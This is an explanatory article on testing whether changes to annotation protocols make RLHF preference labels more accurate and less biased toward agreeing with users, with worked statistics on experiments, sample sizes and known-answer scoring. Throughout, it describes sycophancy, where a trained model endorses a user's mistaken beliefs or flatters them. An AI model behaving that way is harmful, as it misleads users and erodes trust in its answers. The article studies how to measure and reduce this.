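# Measuring whether an annotation protocol makes preference labels more accurate

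## Preference labels, agreement bias and what a protocol is meant to change

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build AI assistants collect many such labels and use them to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind the assistants, to give answers that people like. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One weakness of the method is that people do not always prefer the accurate answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters are somewhat more likely to pick an answer that matches the user's views. Labels show agreement bias when they favour an answer more than its accuracy warrants because it matches what the user or the rater believes. A model trained on such labels may become sycophantic, meaning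 that it endorses a user's mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them.

An annotation protocol specifies how labels are produced: who rates, what raters see, what question they answer, and what help and time they get. Several proposals for reducing agreement bias change the protocol rather than the training algorithm. Whether a given change works has to be tested, and its effect on the labels may differ from its effect on the trained model.

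### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that people use only ten percent of their brains, mentions a paid course that promises to train the other ninety, and asks for the assistant's opinion. Answer A endorses the belief and recommends the course. Answer B explains that healthy people use virtually all of the brain, so there is no idle ninety percent to train. These answers form a mixed pair, meaning that one endorses the user's stated belief and the other does not. Sharma and colleagues used a similar set-up, in which crowd-workers compared a persuasive endorsement of a misconception with a correction that explained the mistake.

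The standard route from comparisons like this to a trained model has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Labellers first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. Labellers then compare answers that the model produces. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine answers at once and split each ranking into pairs. From these pairs the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption links the numbers to the raters' choices as follows:

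P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean an even split between A and B, and a lead of one point for A means that about 73 percent of raters pick it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 40 raters in 100 choose A, the endorsing answer, its best-fitting score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, below B's. Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both doesn't change the predicted split.

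In the last step the language model, now called the policy, produces fresh answers and the reward model scores them in place of the raters. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point π₀, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity to maximise was the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

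where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and a larger β holds it closer to π₀. There are shortcuts. In best-of-N sampling the policy stays as it is, draws N answers, and the one with the highest reward goes to the user. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a preference label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can reproduce whatever tendency lay behind the choices. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Lambert also describes preference training as one of several stages in current training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check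 the result. Developers mix human labels with labels from AI models, in proportions that outsiders do not know for the latest systems. A better protocol for human raters therefore affects only part of the training signal.

### Two reasons to prefer the endorsing answer

A rater may pick answer A because she believes the ten-percent claim herself, and would pick it no matter who had asked. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call this self-agreement in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Another rater knows the claim is false but picks A because it seems supportive and spares the user embarrassment, while B reads like a rebuke.

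The two votes are identical in the label set but need different remedies. Hiding the user's opinion would not correct the first rater's vote, because she holds the mistaken belief herself. The second rater already knows what is in an encyclopedia article on the brain, so providing one would help little.

Both reasons can apply when the rater also wrote the prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. A worker who believed the ten-percent claim would have been choosing whether to be told she was right. People tend to enjoy that, and participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated affirming answers as higher in quality. John Schulman,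 a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, and calls the choice "important and understudied" in a remark quoted by the newsletter Interconnects. Shapira and colleagues conjecture something similar. If self-agreement contributes much to the bias, labels from the prompt's author should produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from someone else.

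Some labels are wrong for reasons other than agreement bias. A rater who has never thought about brain use, and can't look it up, may wrongly choose A because it is better written, not because they already believe what it says. A protocol that helps this rater can make the labels more accurate without changing agreement bias.

### What the protocols change

The set-up almost certainly affects the labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question was enough to shift people's stated preferences, though the aim was to make those preferences fit a mathematical model rather than to make them more factually accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three public label sets and concluded that the measured preference depends on who answers, which examples they see and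 what judgment the protocol asks for. Five kinds of protocol change are the main candidates for reducing agreement bias.

| Protocol | What changes in the example | Source of bias it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the opinion | Raters see a neutral question about the course, without the user's belief | Siding with the user |
| Instructions that reward honest disagreement | The guidelines tell raters to prefer a correct answer even if it contradicts the user | Siding with the user |
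| Raters who did not write the prompt | Someone other than the user compares A and B | Self-agreement by the prompt's author |
| Evidence or AI assistance | Raters get a reference text, or arguments from AI systems, about brain use | Self-agreement, and plain lack of knowledge |
| Feedback after outcomes | Raters learn what became of a user who paid for the course, then judge | Mainly approval of a pleasing answer; an outcome can also expose a false belief that the rater shares |

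Hiding a user's opinion from raters can take more than deleting the sentence that states it. Users also convey beliefs through the wording of a question, as in Shapira and colleagues' example, "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" The answers can reveal the belief too, for instance if one opens with a statement that the user is right. The sentence that states the belief may also contain information a rater needs to judge helpfulness, such as the user's plan to spend money.

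Instructions cannot give annotators knowledge they lack. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Instructions also have to rank goals that conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations, so the training and evaluation labels came from protocols that ranked truthfulness differently.

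An independent rater helps only to the extent that their errors differ from the user's. The rater may well share a misconception as common as the ten-percent claim. Lambert also mentions a practical problem. If the person who wrote the prompt is not allowed to label the answers, a conversation of several turns cannot simply continue from the chosen answer in real time.

Evidence and AI assistance are meant to help raters who are sincerely wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with existing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims with the help of either a debate between AI systems or a single AI consultant. The task is similar to preference labelling but not the same, because participants judged claims instead of comparing answers to a user. A persuasive assistant can also talk raters out of correct beliefs.

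Collecting feedback after outcomes is based on a different explanation of why ratings are inaccurate. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a rater who judges an answer immediately has to predict how things will turn out, and that the answer influences this prediction. For example, a user may give a good rating to a shopping assistant that falsely promises an 8K television, then change their mind when the television arrives. In their method, a language model simulates the user's decision and its result, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing both. In most of their experiments, the evaluator was also a language model, standing in for a person. The approach suits advice with visible consequences, like the decision to buy the brain course. It is less useful for simple questions of fact, where the user may never find out that the answer was wrong.

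### When agreement is right

Agreeing with the user can still be correct. If the user had written instead that people use nearly all of their brains and that the course looks like a swindle, the answer that sides with the user would be the accurate one, and a rater would be right to pick it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines the distinction using c for the user's claim, y for the model's response and y\* for the true answer. Sycophantic agreement is y = c with y\* ≠ c, and genuine agreement is y = c with y\* = c. For example, a model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5, but not if it agrees that the answer is 6.

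Counting how often labels side with the user cannot show whether the labels are biased. A protocol that taught raters to vote against the user every time would look perfect on prompts where the user's belief is false and fail on every prompt where it is true. Instructions that encourage disagreement risk causing this kind of over-correction, and detecting it requires items on which the user is right.

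Many claims have no true answer to compare with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort users' claims into seven classes: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. The last three cover much of ordinary conversation. If the user says the course would be worth the money because evenings with other students are fun, an answer that accepts this makes no factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts warmth, politeness or genuine agreement as sycophancy only when they compromise independent judgment or appropriate correction. This definition is wider than the factual one because it can also apply to answers that contain nothing false, such as groundless praise for a weak poem.

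Accuracy on factual items does not carry over to judgments about praise or taste. Raters who become better at spotting false statements about the brain may be no better at telling deserved praise from flattery, and they may start to mark down answers that rightly defer to a user's taste. What counts as a good label in these cases depends partly on a decision about values, which people cannot look up in an answer key.

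### Four places to measure

An evaluator can look for a protocol's effect at four points between the rater and the finished model. The first, closest to the rater, is accuracy on known-answer items, which are prompts whose correct answer someone has checked independently. If the protocol works at this point, raters choose the accurate answer more often. The second test measures how much the user's stated opinion alone changes the labels. It keeps the two answers the same and changes only the opinion, and the resulting change in how often raters prefer a given answer is called the agreement shift.

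These two measurements can disagree, as an invented case makes plain. Of 100 raters, 30 believe the ten-percent claim and always choose A. The other 70 know better, but 10 of them choose A out of kindness when the user believes the claim. A gets 40 votes, and the labels are 60 percent accurate. When the user states the opposite opinion, the 10 kind raters switch to B and A gets 30 votes, an agreement shift of 10 points. Now compare two protocols:

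| Protocol | Accuracy when the user believes the claim | Agreement shift |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion visible, no help | 60% | 10 points |
| Opinion hidden | 70% | 0 points |
| Opinion visible, evidence that convinces 20 of the 30 believers | 80% | 10 points |

Showing raters evidence produces more accurate labels than hiding the user's opinion, but hiding the opinion removes the agreement shift. Self-agreement lowers accuracy without producing a shift, because a rater's own belief doesn't change when the user's does. Measuring only the shift would therefore miss self-agreement, and measuring only accuracy would not show whether a protocol had reduced self-agreement or agreement with the user.

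The third point is the reward model trained on each label set. The reward gap is the model's mean reward for answers that endorse false beliefs minus its mean reward for answers that correct them, so a more negative gap means the model favors corrections more strongly. Fitted to the invented pair alone, the formula given earlier yields gaps of about −0.41, −0.85 and −1.39 for the three protocols, in the order of the table. A real reward model has to fit many thousands of different prompts, so its gap on new prompts must be measured and cannot be calculated from the labels.

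The last thing to measure is the policy after training or best-of-N selection against that reward. It should correct a user who believes the ten-percent claim and still agree with a user who is right. Users of the assistant will see this behaviour, but it is the measurement furthest from the raters. The labels, the starting model, the choice of training prompts and the strength of the optimisation all affect it.

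## Setting up the comparison between protocols

All four measurements start from label sets collected under different protocols, which should differ only in the protocol used. Suppose a company gives its raters new instructions in May and finds their labels five points more accurate than in April. The May prompts may have been easier, the model's answers may have been easier to tell apart, or the raters may have improved with practice. A randomised experiment rules out these explanations. Comparing existing label sets is much cheaper but cannot rule out most of them.

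### Random assignment and a baseline

The evaluator first fixes a list of prompts and the two answers to each that raters will compare. She then randomly assigns raters to groups, called arms, that each work under a different protocol. The baseline arm uses the current protocol. With enough raters, every arm will contain similar shares of people who believe the ten-percent claim, people who hate to contradict anyone and people who want to finish early. If accuracy differs between arms by more than chance would explain, the protocol is the likely cause.

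A test of accuracy needs an answer key from outside the experiment, not one made from the baseline group's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment on a related task, in which people tagged 200 quotes using a fixed list of labels, five people to a quote. The baseline group worked alone, and other groups saw tags suggested by a language model in one of three formats. This design allows a clean comparison of the formats, but the baseline group's tags also served as the "crowd truth", so a suggestion that corrected a common human mistake would count as an error.

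Random assignment can also work within each rater. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people make ten decisions each. Everyone made three or four decisions without AI, three or four after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and three or four after talking to a more sycophantic one, in random order, so each person served as their own comparison. This design suits a protocol that raters can switch in and out of. For example, an evaluator could hide the user's opinion on every second item. Testing instructions requires separate groups of raters, because a rater who has read that a correct answer should win even if it contradicts the user can't forget it on the next item.

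Dropout can make randomly assigned groups differ. If one arm has to read a reference text before each label, impatient raters will leave that arm sooner, and those who finish will be more careful than the baseline group for reasons unrelated to the text. Conlon and Schwardmann preregistered their exclusion rules, and their attention and comprehension checks removed 13.6 percent of recruits before those recruits completed any task. Excluding raters later is riskier, so the evaluator should keep the labels of everyone she assigned and report how many people left each arm.

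Each pair should appear in both orders equally often in every arm, because some raters favour whichever answer they read first. Every arm should also use the same wording, except where the wording is part of the test.

### Time, pay and effort

A protocol can raise accuracy simply because raters try harder. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a simple model in which a rater either treats an item carefully or flips a coin. If raters take care over a share c of the labels, and a careful label is right with probability a, then

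accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) / 2.

Suppose careful labels are right 80 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent. If raters take care over two-thirds of the items, accuracy is 70 percent, and if they take care over five-sixths, it is 75 percent. Accuracy rises by five points even though the careful labels are as biased as before. The paper points out that annotators may adjust their effort in response to how the company sets up the work, so better pay in one arm could produce this gain on its own.

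Where possible, equal hourly pay and equal time per item keep the effects of pay and time from being mistaken for an effect of the protocol. Equal time may not be possible if one protocol has annotators read an article about the brain, which takes a few minutes. The evaluator can then add a third arm that gets the extra minutes without the article. If she can't afford a third arm, she should at least record time and pay in each arm, so that readers can see how much time and money each protocol took.

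### Ties and majority votes

Scoring rules can matter as much as the protocol. In a set of 100 labels on items with known answers, 50 might come from raters who know the right answer, 10 from raters who confidently believe the wrong one, and 40 from raters who have no idea. If raters must choose, about half of the 40 guess correctly and accuracy is about 70 percent. If they can instead answer "no preference" and all 40 do, an evaluator who discards ties will report 50 right out of 60, or 83 percent, even though the raters know no more than before. Counting each tie as half right brings the score back to 70 percent.

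Majority votes create a similar problem. If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. An evaluator who compared single labels in the baseline with majority votes in the new arm would credit the protocol with a gain that came from voting. Voting can also lower accuracy on items that most raters get wrong. If only 40 percent of raters get an item right, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues, who had five people judge each pair in their test of misconceptions, reported results for both the average rater and the majority. Evaluators should choose their rules for processing labels before they see any, and apply the same rules to every arm.

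### How many labels, and from how many raters

Small gains need large samples. For two arms of equal size, the standard formula for the number of labels in each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is accuracy under the baseline and p₂ is accuracy under the new protocol. Setting z₁ = 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no real difference. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 70 to 75 percent,

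n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250 labels per arm.

A rise to 80 percent would need only about 290 labels per arm, while a rise to 72 percent would need about 8,100.

The formula assumes that every label is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice a rater gives many labels, and a well-informed rater tends to get many of them right. The intra-rater correlation ρ measures this. At ρ = 0, a rater's success on one item tells you nothing about the next. At ρ = 1, each rater is either always right or always wrong. If every rater gives m labels, the evaluator multiplies n by the design effect,

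D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.1, D is 2.9, and the experiment needs about 3,600 labels per arm. The table shows the same calculation for other workloads.

| Labels per rater | Design effect at ρ = 0.1 | Labels needed per arm | Raters needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1,750 | 350 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 3,600 | 180 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 13,600 | 136 |

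Asking the same raters for more labels soon stops helping. This experiment needs at least 125 raters per arm, however many labels each rater gives. The 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot with a few dozen raters would give a better estimate.

If every rater works under both protocols, differences between raters largely cancel. The multiplier falls to 1 − ρ, so about 1,120 labels per protocol are enough. This assumes that each rater does equally well, relative to the others, under both protocols.

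Many annotation experiments are far smaller. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a comparison of three formats for preference labels: a plain choice, a five-point scale and a new format based on fuzzy sets. Fifteen annotators were randomly assigned, five to each format. If their intra-rater correlation were 0.1, the five raters in each arm could never provide more information than 50 independent labels, however many they produced. An experiment of that size could detect a rise in accuracy from 70 percent to about 91 percent, but not a much smaller one.

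Labels cluster by prompt as well as by rater, so an experiment with 3,600 labels on ten prompts provides very little evidence about how the protocol performs on other prompts. Because both arms label the same items, an item's difficulty cancels out of the difference between them, but the protocol's benefit may still vary from item to item. For example, evidence might change many votes on an item about the brain but none on an item about vaccines. The evaluator should therefore spread the labels over several hundred prompts and calculate the uncertainty by resampling both raters and prompts.

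### Errors that raters share

Another weakness of the fuzzy-set experiment, common in work on annotation, is that it judged quality by consistency, which doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. Its main measure was agreement between annotators, which was 17.9 percent higher with the new format than with a plain choice. It also tested whether annotators repeated their own choices a week later.

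Suppose 90 of 100 raters believe the ten-percent claim and wrongly choose answer A. Two raters picked at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Now suppose that some evidence persuades 30 of the 90 to switch to the correct answer. Accuracy rises from 10 to 40 percent, but agreement falls to 52 percent. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would reject a protocol that showed raters this evidence, even though it made their labels more accurate.

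Raters may share errors because of their working conditions as well as their beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. Raters who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, could all shift in this direction, and collecting more labels from them would not cancel the shift.

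In the paper's arithmetic, if a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, and the state changes the probability of choosing a given answer by δ, the average preference shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points, however many labels there are. Correlation between raters makes the estimate less certain but does not change the size of the shift. The design effect is calculated as before, with groups of raters in place of groups of labels. If 1,000 raters with one label each work in groups of 200, and the correlation within a group is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

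These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, where workers look at violent or abusive material all day, and it may not apply to people who compare chatbot answers.

An evaluator should randomise the assignment of protocols within each contractor and each week. If one contractor handles the baseline and another handles the new protocol, a 3-point shift at one of them could account for more than half of a 5-point gain. Randomising puts the shift into both arms, so it cancels out of the difference unless one protocol makes raters more susceptible to it. Keeping rater identifiers and timestamps also lets the evaluator check whether labels drift during a long session, or whether many raters change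 at once after new guidelines arrive.

### Noise from the wording of a question

Raters can also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not record a stable preference. They examined an existing dataset in which annotators had scored how harmful requests were from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 cases, the same annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

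They also ran a small survey in which 15 participants scored two pairs of equivalent requests. The average score for a pair moved by a mean of 17.7 points when the wording changed. With so few people and pairs, this estimate is very uncertain, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. About 13 percent of participants, or two people, had a difference of 15 points or more on either pair. This is hard to reconcile with a mean shift of 17.7, which would ordinarily require many more of the 15 to move that far. The survey also measured harm scores rather than choices between two answers. The result is a reason to check for framing effects in a protocol experiment, but the 17.7 figure is not a sound basis for a sample-size calculation.

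It takes fairly little work to check whether answer order or question wording affects the labels. The evaluator can show each rater a few items twice, some with the answers swapped and some with the question reworded. If she is testing new instructions, she can write several versions with the same meaning and assign them at random. With only one version, a gain might come from a single well-chosen phrase and disappear when somebody edits the guidelines.

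However, consistency checks can miss differing interpretations and false beliefs. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may understand "helpful" as "informative" while another understands it as "emotionally supportive", and both may apply their reading consistently. A rater who believes the ten-percent claim is consistent too. Known-answer items can expose the false belief, and interviews with raters can show how they understood the question.

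### Comparing label sets that already exist

An experiment with 3,600 labels in each arm costs money, and large label sets are free. Researchers have therefore looked for agreement bias in labels that other people collected.

Sharma and colleagues did this in 2023 with HH-RLHF, the public label set that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the part about helpfulness and had the language model GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. Each feature φ took the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

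P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

All else equal, a single feature changed the probability that an answer would win by at most about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a regression weight of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not seen, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

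The weights describe associations, which a feature missing from the list could explain. For example, a refusal probably matches the user's preferences less well, but raters may dislike it because it is a refusal. Sharma and colleagues left out one known feature at a time to see how much the other weights changed, and the general pattern held. This shows how much it would matter if a feature similar to the known ones were missing, but it can't rule out an important feature that nobody thought of. The analysis also covers only one set of labels, so it can suggest that agreement bias exists but can't show which protocol would reduce it.

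Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared label sets in 2026. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, where website visitors ask two models questions and vote for the better answer, and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries chose among four answers. They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim.

A language model graded the answers in two steps. It first judged whether each claim was valid, using the seven classes described earlier, and then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The main result is a win–loss margin. If S⁺ is the score of the answer that the rater chose and S⁻ the score of the other, then

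margin = P(S⁺ > S⁻) − P(S⁺ < S⁻).

A positive margin means raters chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one. The last column below leaves out pairs in which both answers had the same score.

| Label set | Chosen answer more validating | Equal | Chosen answer less validating | Margin | More validating, among unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
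| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

Part of this preference is harmless, because some of the users were right. The picture changes when the claims are separated by validity.

| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
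| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On invalid moral claims, Arena voters strongly favoured the more validating answer, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. The category is somewhat imprecise because prompts contained more than two claims on average and the analysis sorted each prompt by its least valid claim. The invalid claim in a "moral" prompt may therefore have been about something else.

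The effect looks much weaker in a simpler count. The grader also marked whether each answer agreed with a claim it should have corrected. Chosen answers did this more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Chosen answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. Some of the annotators' apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of unwarranted criticism.

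### How far to trust the grader

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the grader's labels with human labels. Three of them labelled 299 answers, discussed the cases where they differed and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers, or 92 percent. In all 24 disagreements, the grader found inappropriate agreement where the majority found none. It also matched the labels agreed by experts on 92 of 99 further items.

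Both tests concern the yes-or-no judgment about inappropriate agreement, but the margins depend on the seven-step scale, for which the evidence is weaker. Two other language models graded the same pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54 to 61 percent of cases. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.29 to 0.41.

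With every grader, the margin was still positive in every label set and smallest in Community Alignment. The order of the other two label sets depended on the grader. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the margin was 10.2 points for Chatbot Arena and 7.1 for HH-RLHF, which reverses their order in the main result. A two-point difference between those two label sets is therefore too small to interpret.

### Why the difference cannot be credited to the protocol

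Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the 25.7-point difference on invalid moral claims partly reflects the protocol, because an Arena visitor may pick whatever they personally like while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. They recommend changing how companies collect preference data. Their explanation is plausible, but their data can't distinguish it from several others.

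The prompts differ between datasets. About 92 percent of the HH-RLHF examples involve factual claims, compared with 59 percent in Community Alignment, where users talk much more about morality, relationships and themselves. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. Looking only at invalid moral claims removes some of this difference, but those prompts can still range from a mild complaint about a colleague to a furious demand for support. The margin also varies with what users have at stake, rising from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena but falling from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

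The answers shown to raters also differ between datasets, and raters can only favour flattery if one answer flatters more than the other. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally validating in 70 percent of pairs, and these ties pull the margin towards zero whatever the raters prefer. When ties are excluded, raters chose the more validating answer about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, so their margins differ because they have different numbers of ties. The rate in Community Alignment was still lower, at 52 percent, which ties do not explain.

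Finally, the raters differ. Chatbot Arena's votes come from visitors who chose to use the site, HH-RLHF's labels from paid crowdworkers acting as users, and Community Alignment's from annotators in several countries. Restricting Community Alignment to English left its overall margin almost unchanged, at 0.7 points. Restricting it to annotators in the United States gave mixed results, including margins of +10.1 on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims that people made about themselves. There were too few US comparisons on invalid moral claims to report, so it is unknown whether the contrast with Chatbot Arena holds among American raters.

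Statistical adjustment, such as reweighting each label set to the same mix of claims, could help only with differences that researchers have measured. A more direct solution would be to randomly assign new raters to the two protocols and have them label the Arena pairs that contain invalid moral claims. If the margin stayed near +23 under both, the prompts and answers would be the more likely explanation. The same paper's reinforcement-learning experiment does not compare the protocols, because it used prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF but took its rewards from an AI judge instead of the human labels.

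### Whether people prefer agreement in the first place

A protocol can reduce agreement bias only if the baseline labels have some. The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann is a reason not to assume that they do. Participants said which way they were leaning before making decisions such as how much to invest or give away. Of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 percent supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version.

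Participants did not like the second chatbot better. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later conversation. These differences are tiny, and the last is not significant at the 5 percent level. Conlon and Schwardmann note that people may still like sycophancy in itself. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, and it may have offered about as much support as people wanted.

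A second experiment, which compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, suggests the opposite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI over three weeks. People generally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. Much of the difference was associated with feeling understood. The effect is small, but it fits the idea that people welcome some validation and gain little from more. The subject may also matter, since someone describing a quarrel with a partner probably wants support more than someone deciding how to split three dollars with a stranger does.

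Both experiments randomised how the AI behaved and kept the rating questions the same. A test of protocols keeps the answers fixed and changes how people judge them, so neither result shows what a new protocol would do. The results do affect which items to choose. If baseline raters already pick the correction 95 percent of the time, even a perfect protocol can add only five percentage points, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it is useless. A short pilot under the baseline protocol would show which prompts leave room for improvement, provided that the evaluator then collects fresh baseline labels for the experiment. If she reused the pilot labels, items that had scored badly by chance would tend to score better the second time under any protocol.

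## Scoring labels against known answers

After a pilot has shown where raters can improve, the evaluator needs items with known answers to measure the improvement. Each item has a factual claim, a user with an opinion about it, one correct answer and one incorrect answer. A label counts as right if the rater prefers the correct answer. Scoring is easy, so most of the work is choosing and checking the claims and writing the answers.

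### Building the items

A good test item is a claim that a source can settle and some raters get wrong. The claim that people use only ten percent of their brains meets both conditions. Advice and value judgments make poor items, because a rater can reject the official answer for sensible reasons. The 266 misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues compiled for a test with human raters include both. "You should wash chicken before cooking it" is advice, and "inflation is always bad" is partly a value judgment. Three entries concern sugar and children's behaviour. A rater who thinks sugar makes children hyperactive will probably get all three wrong, so they provide less information than three unrelated claims would.

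Next, the evaluator needs an answer key. Several people should check each claim independently, before anyone has seen the labels, and note the source they relied on. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had three trained fact-checkers judge every item and took the majority verdict. They discarded an item if any of the three thought it contained nothing to check.

The two answers should then differ in accuracy and in as little else as possible. If the correct answers are also longer, a rater who always picks the longer one will look well informed. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that a confident tone can also mislead raters. They had language models of that time write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and used hidden instructions to request an authoritative tone in some and a cautious,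 uncertain tone in others. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

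The researchers found factual errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers found errors less than a third as often as the researchers did. The researchers' percentages rest on only about 60 answers per tone, and they knew what they were looking for, but the gap between them and the crowdworkers on assertive answers is very large. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

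Crowdworkers also tended to see factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong prompt. An off-topic answer can still be true, so a general impression of poor quality probably influenced the crowdworkers' factual judgments. A correct but clumsily written answer could lose a comparison for the same reason.

Researchers can control for tone by editing both answers until a separate group of raters finds them equally confident. They can also write a confident and a cautious version of each answer and pair each version of one answer with each version of the other. This takes four pairs per claim, but it also shows whether a protocol makes raters less swayed by confident wording.

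Finally, each claim needs two versions, one with a user who is right and one with a user who is wrong. For the ten-percent claim, one user would doubt it and the other would believe it. No rater should see both versions, because someone who has already considered a claim may judge it better the next time.

### Accuracy for users who are wrong and users who are right

With both kinds of user in the set, the evaluator can calculate three numbers:

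W = the share of labels that favour the correct answer when the user is wrong

R = the share of labels that favour the correct answer when the user is right

balanced accuracy = (W + R) / 2

Raters can improve their balanced accuracy, the average of W and R, only by knowing the facts. A rater who always sides with the user scores 50 percent, because W is 0 and R is 100 percent, and one who always contradicts the user gets the same average with those scores reversed. A rater who flips a coin would also score about 50 percent.

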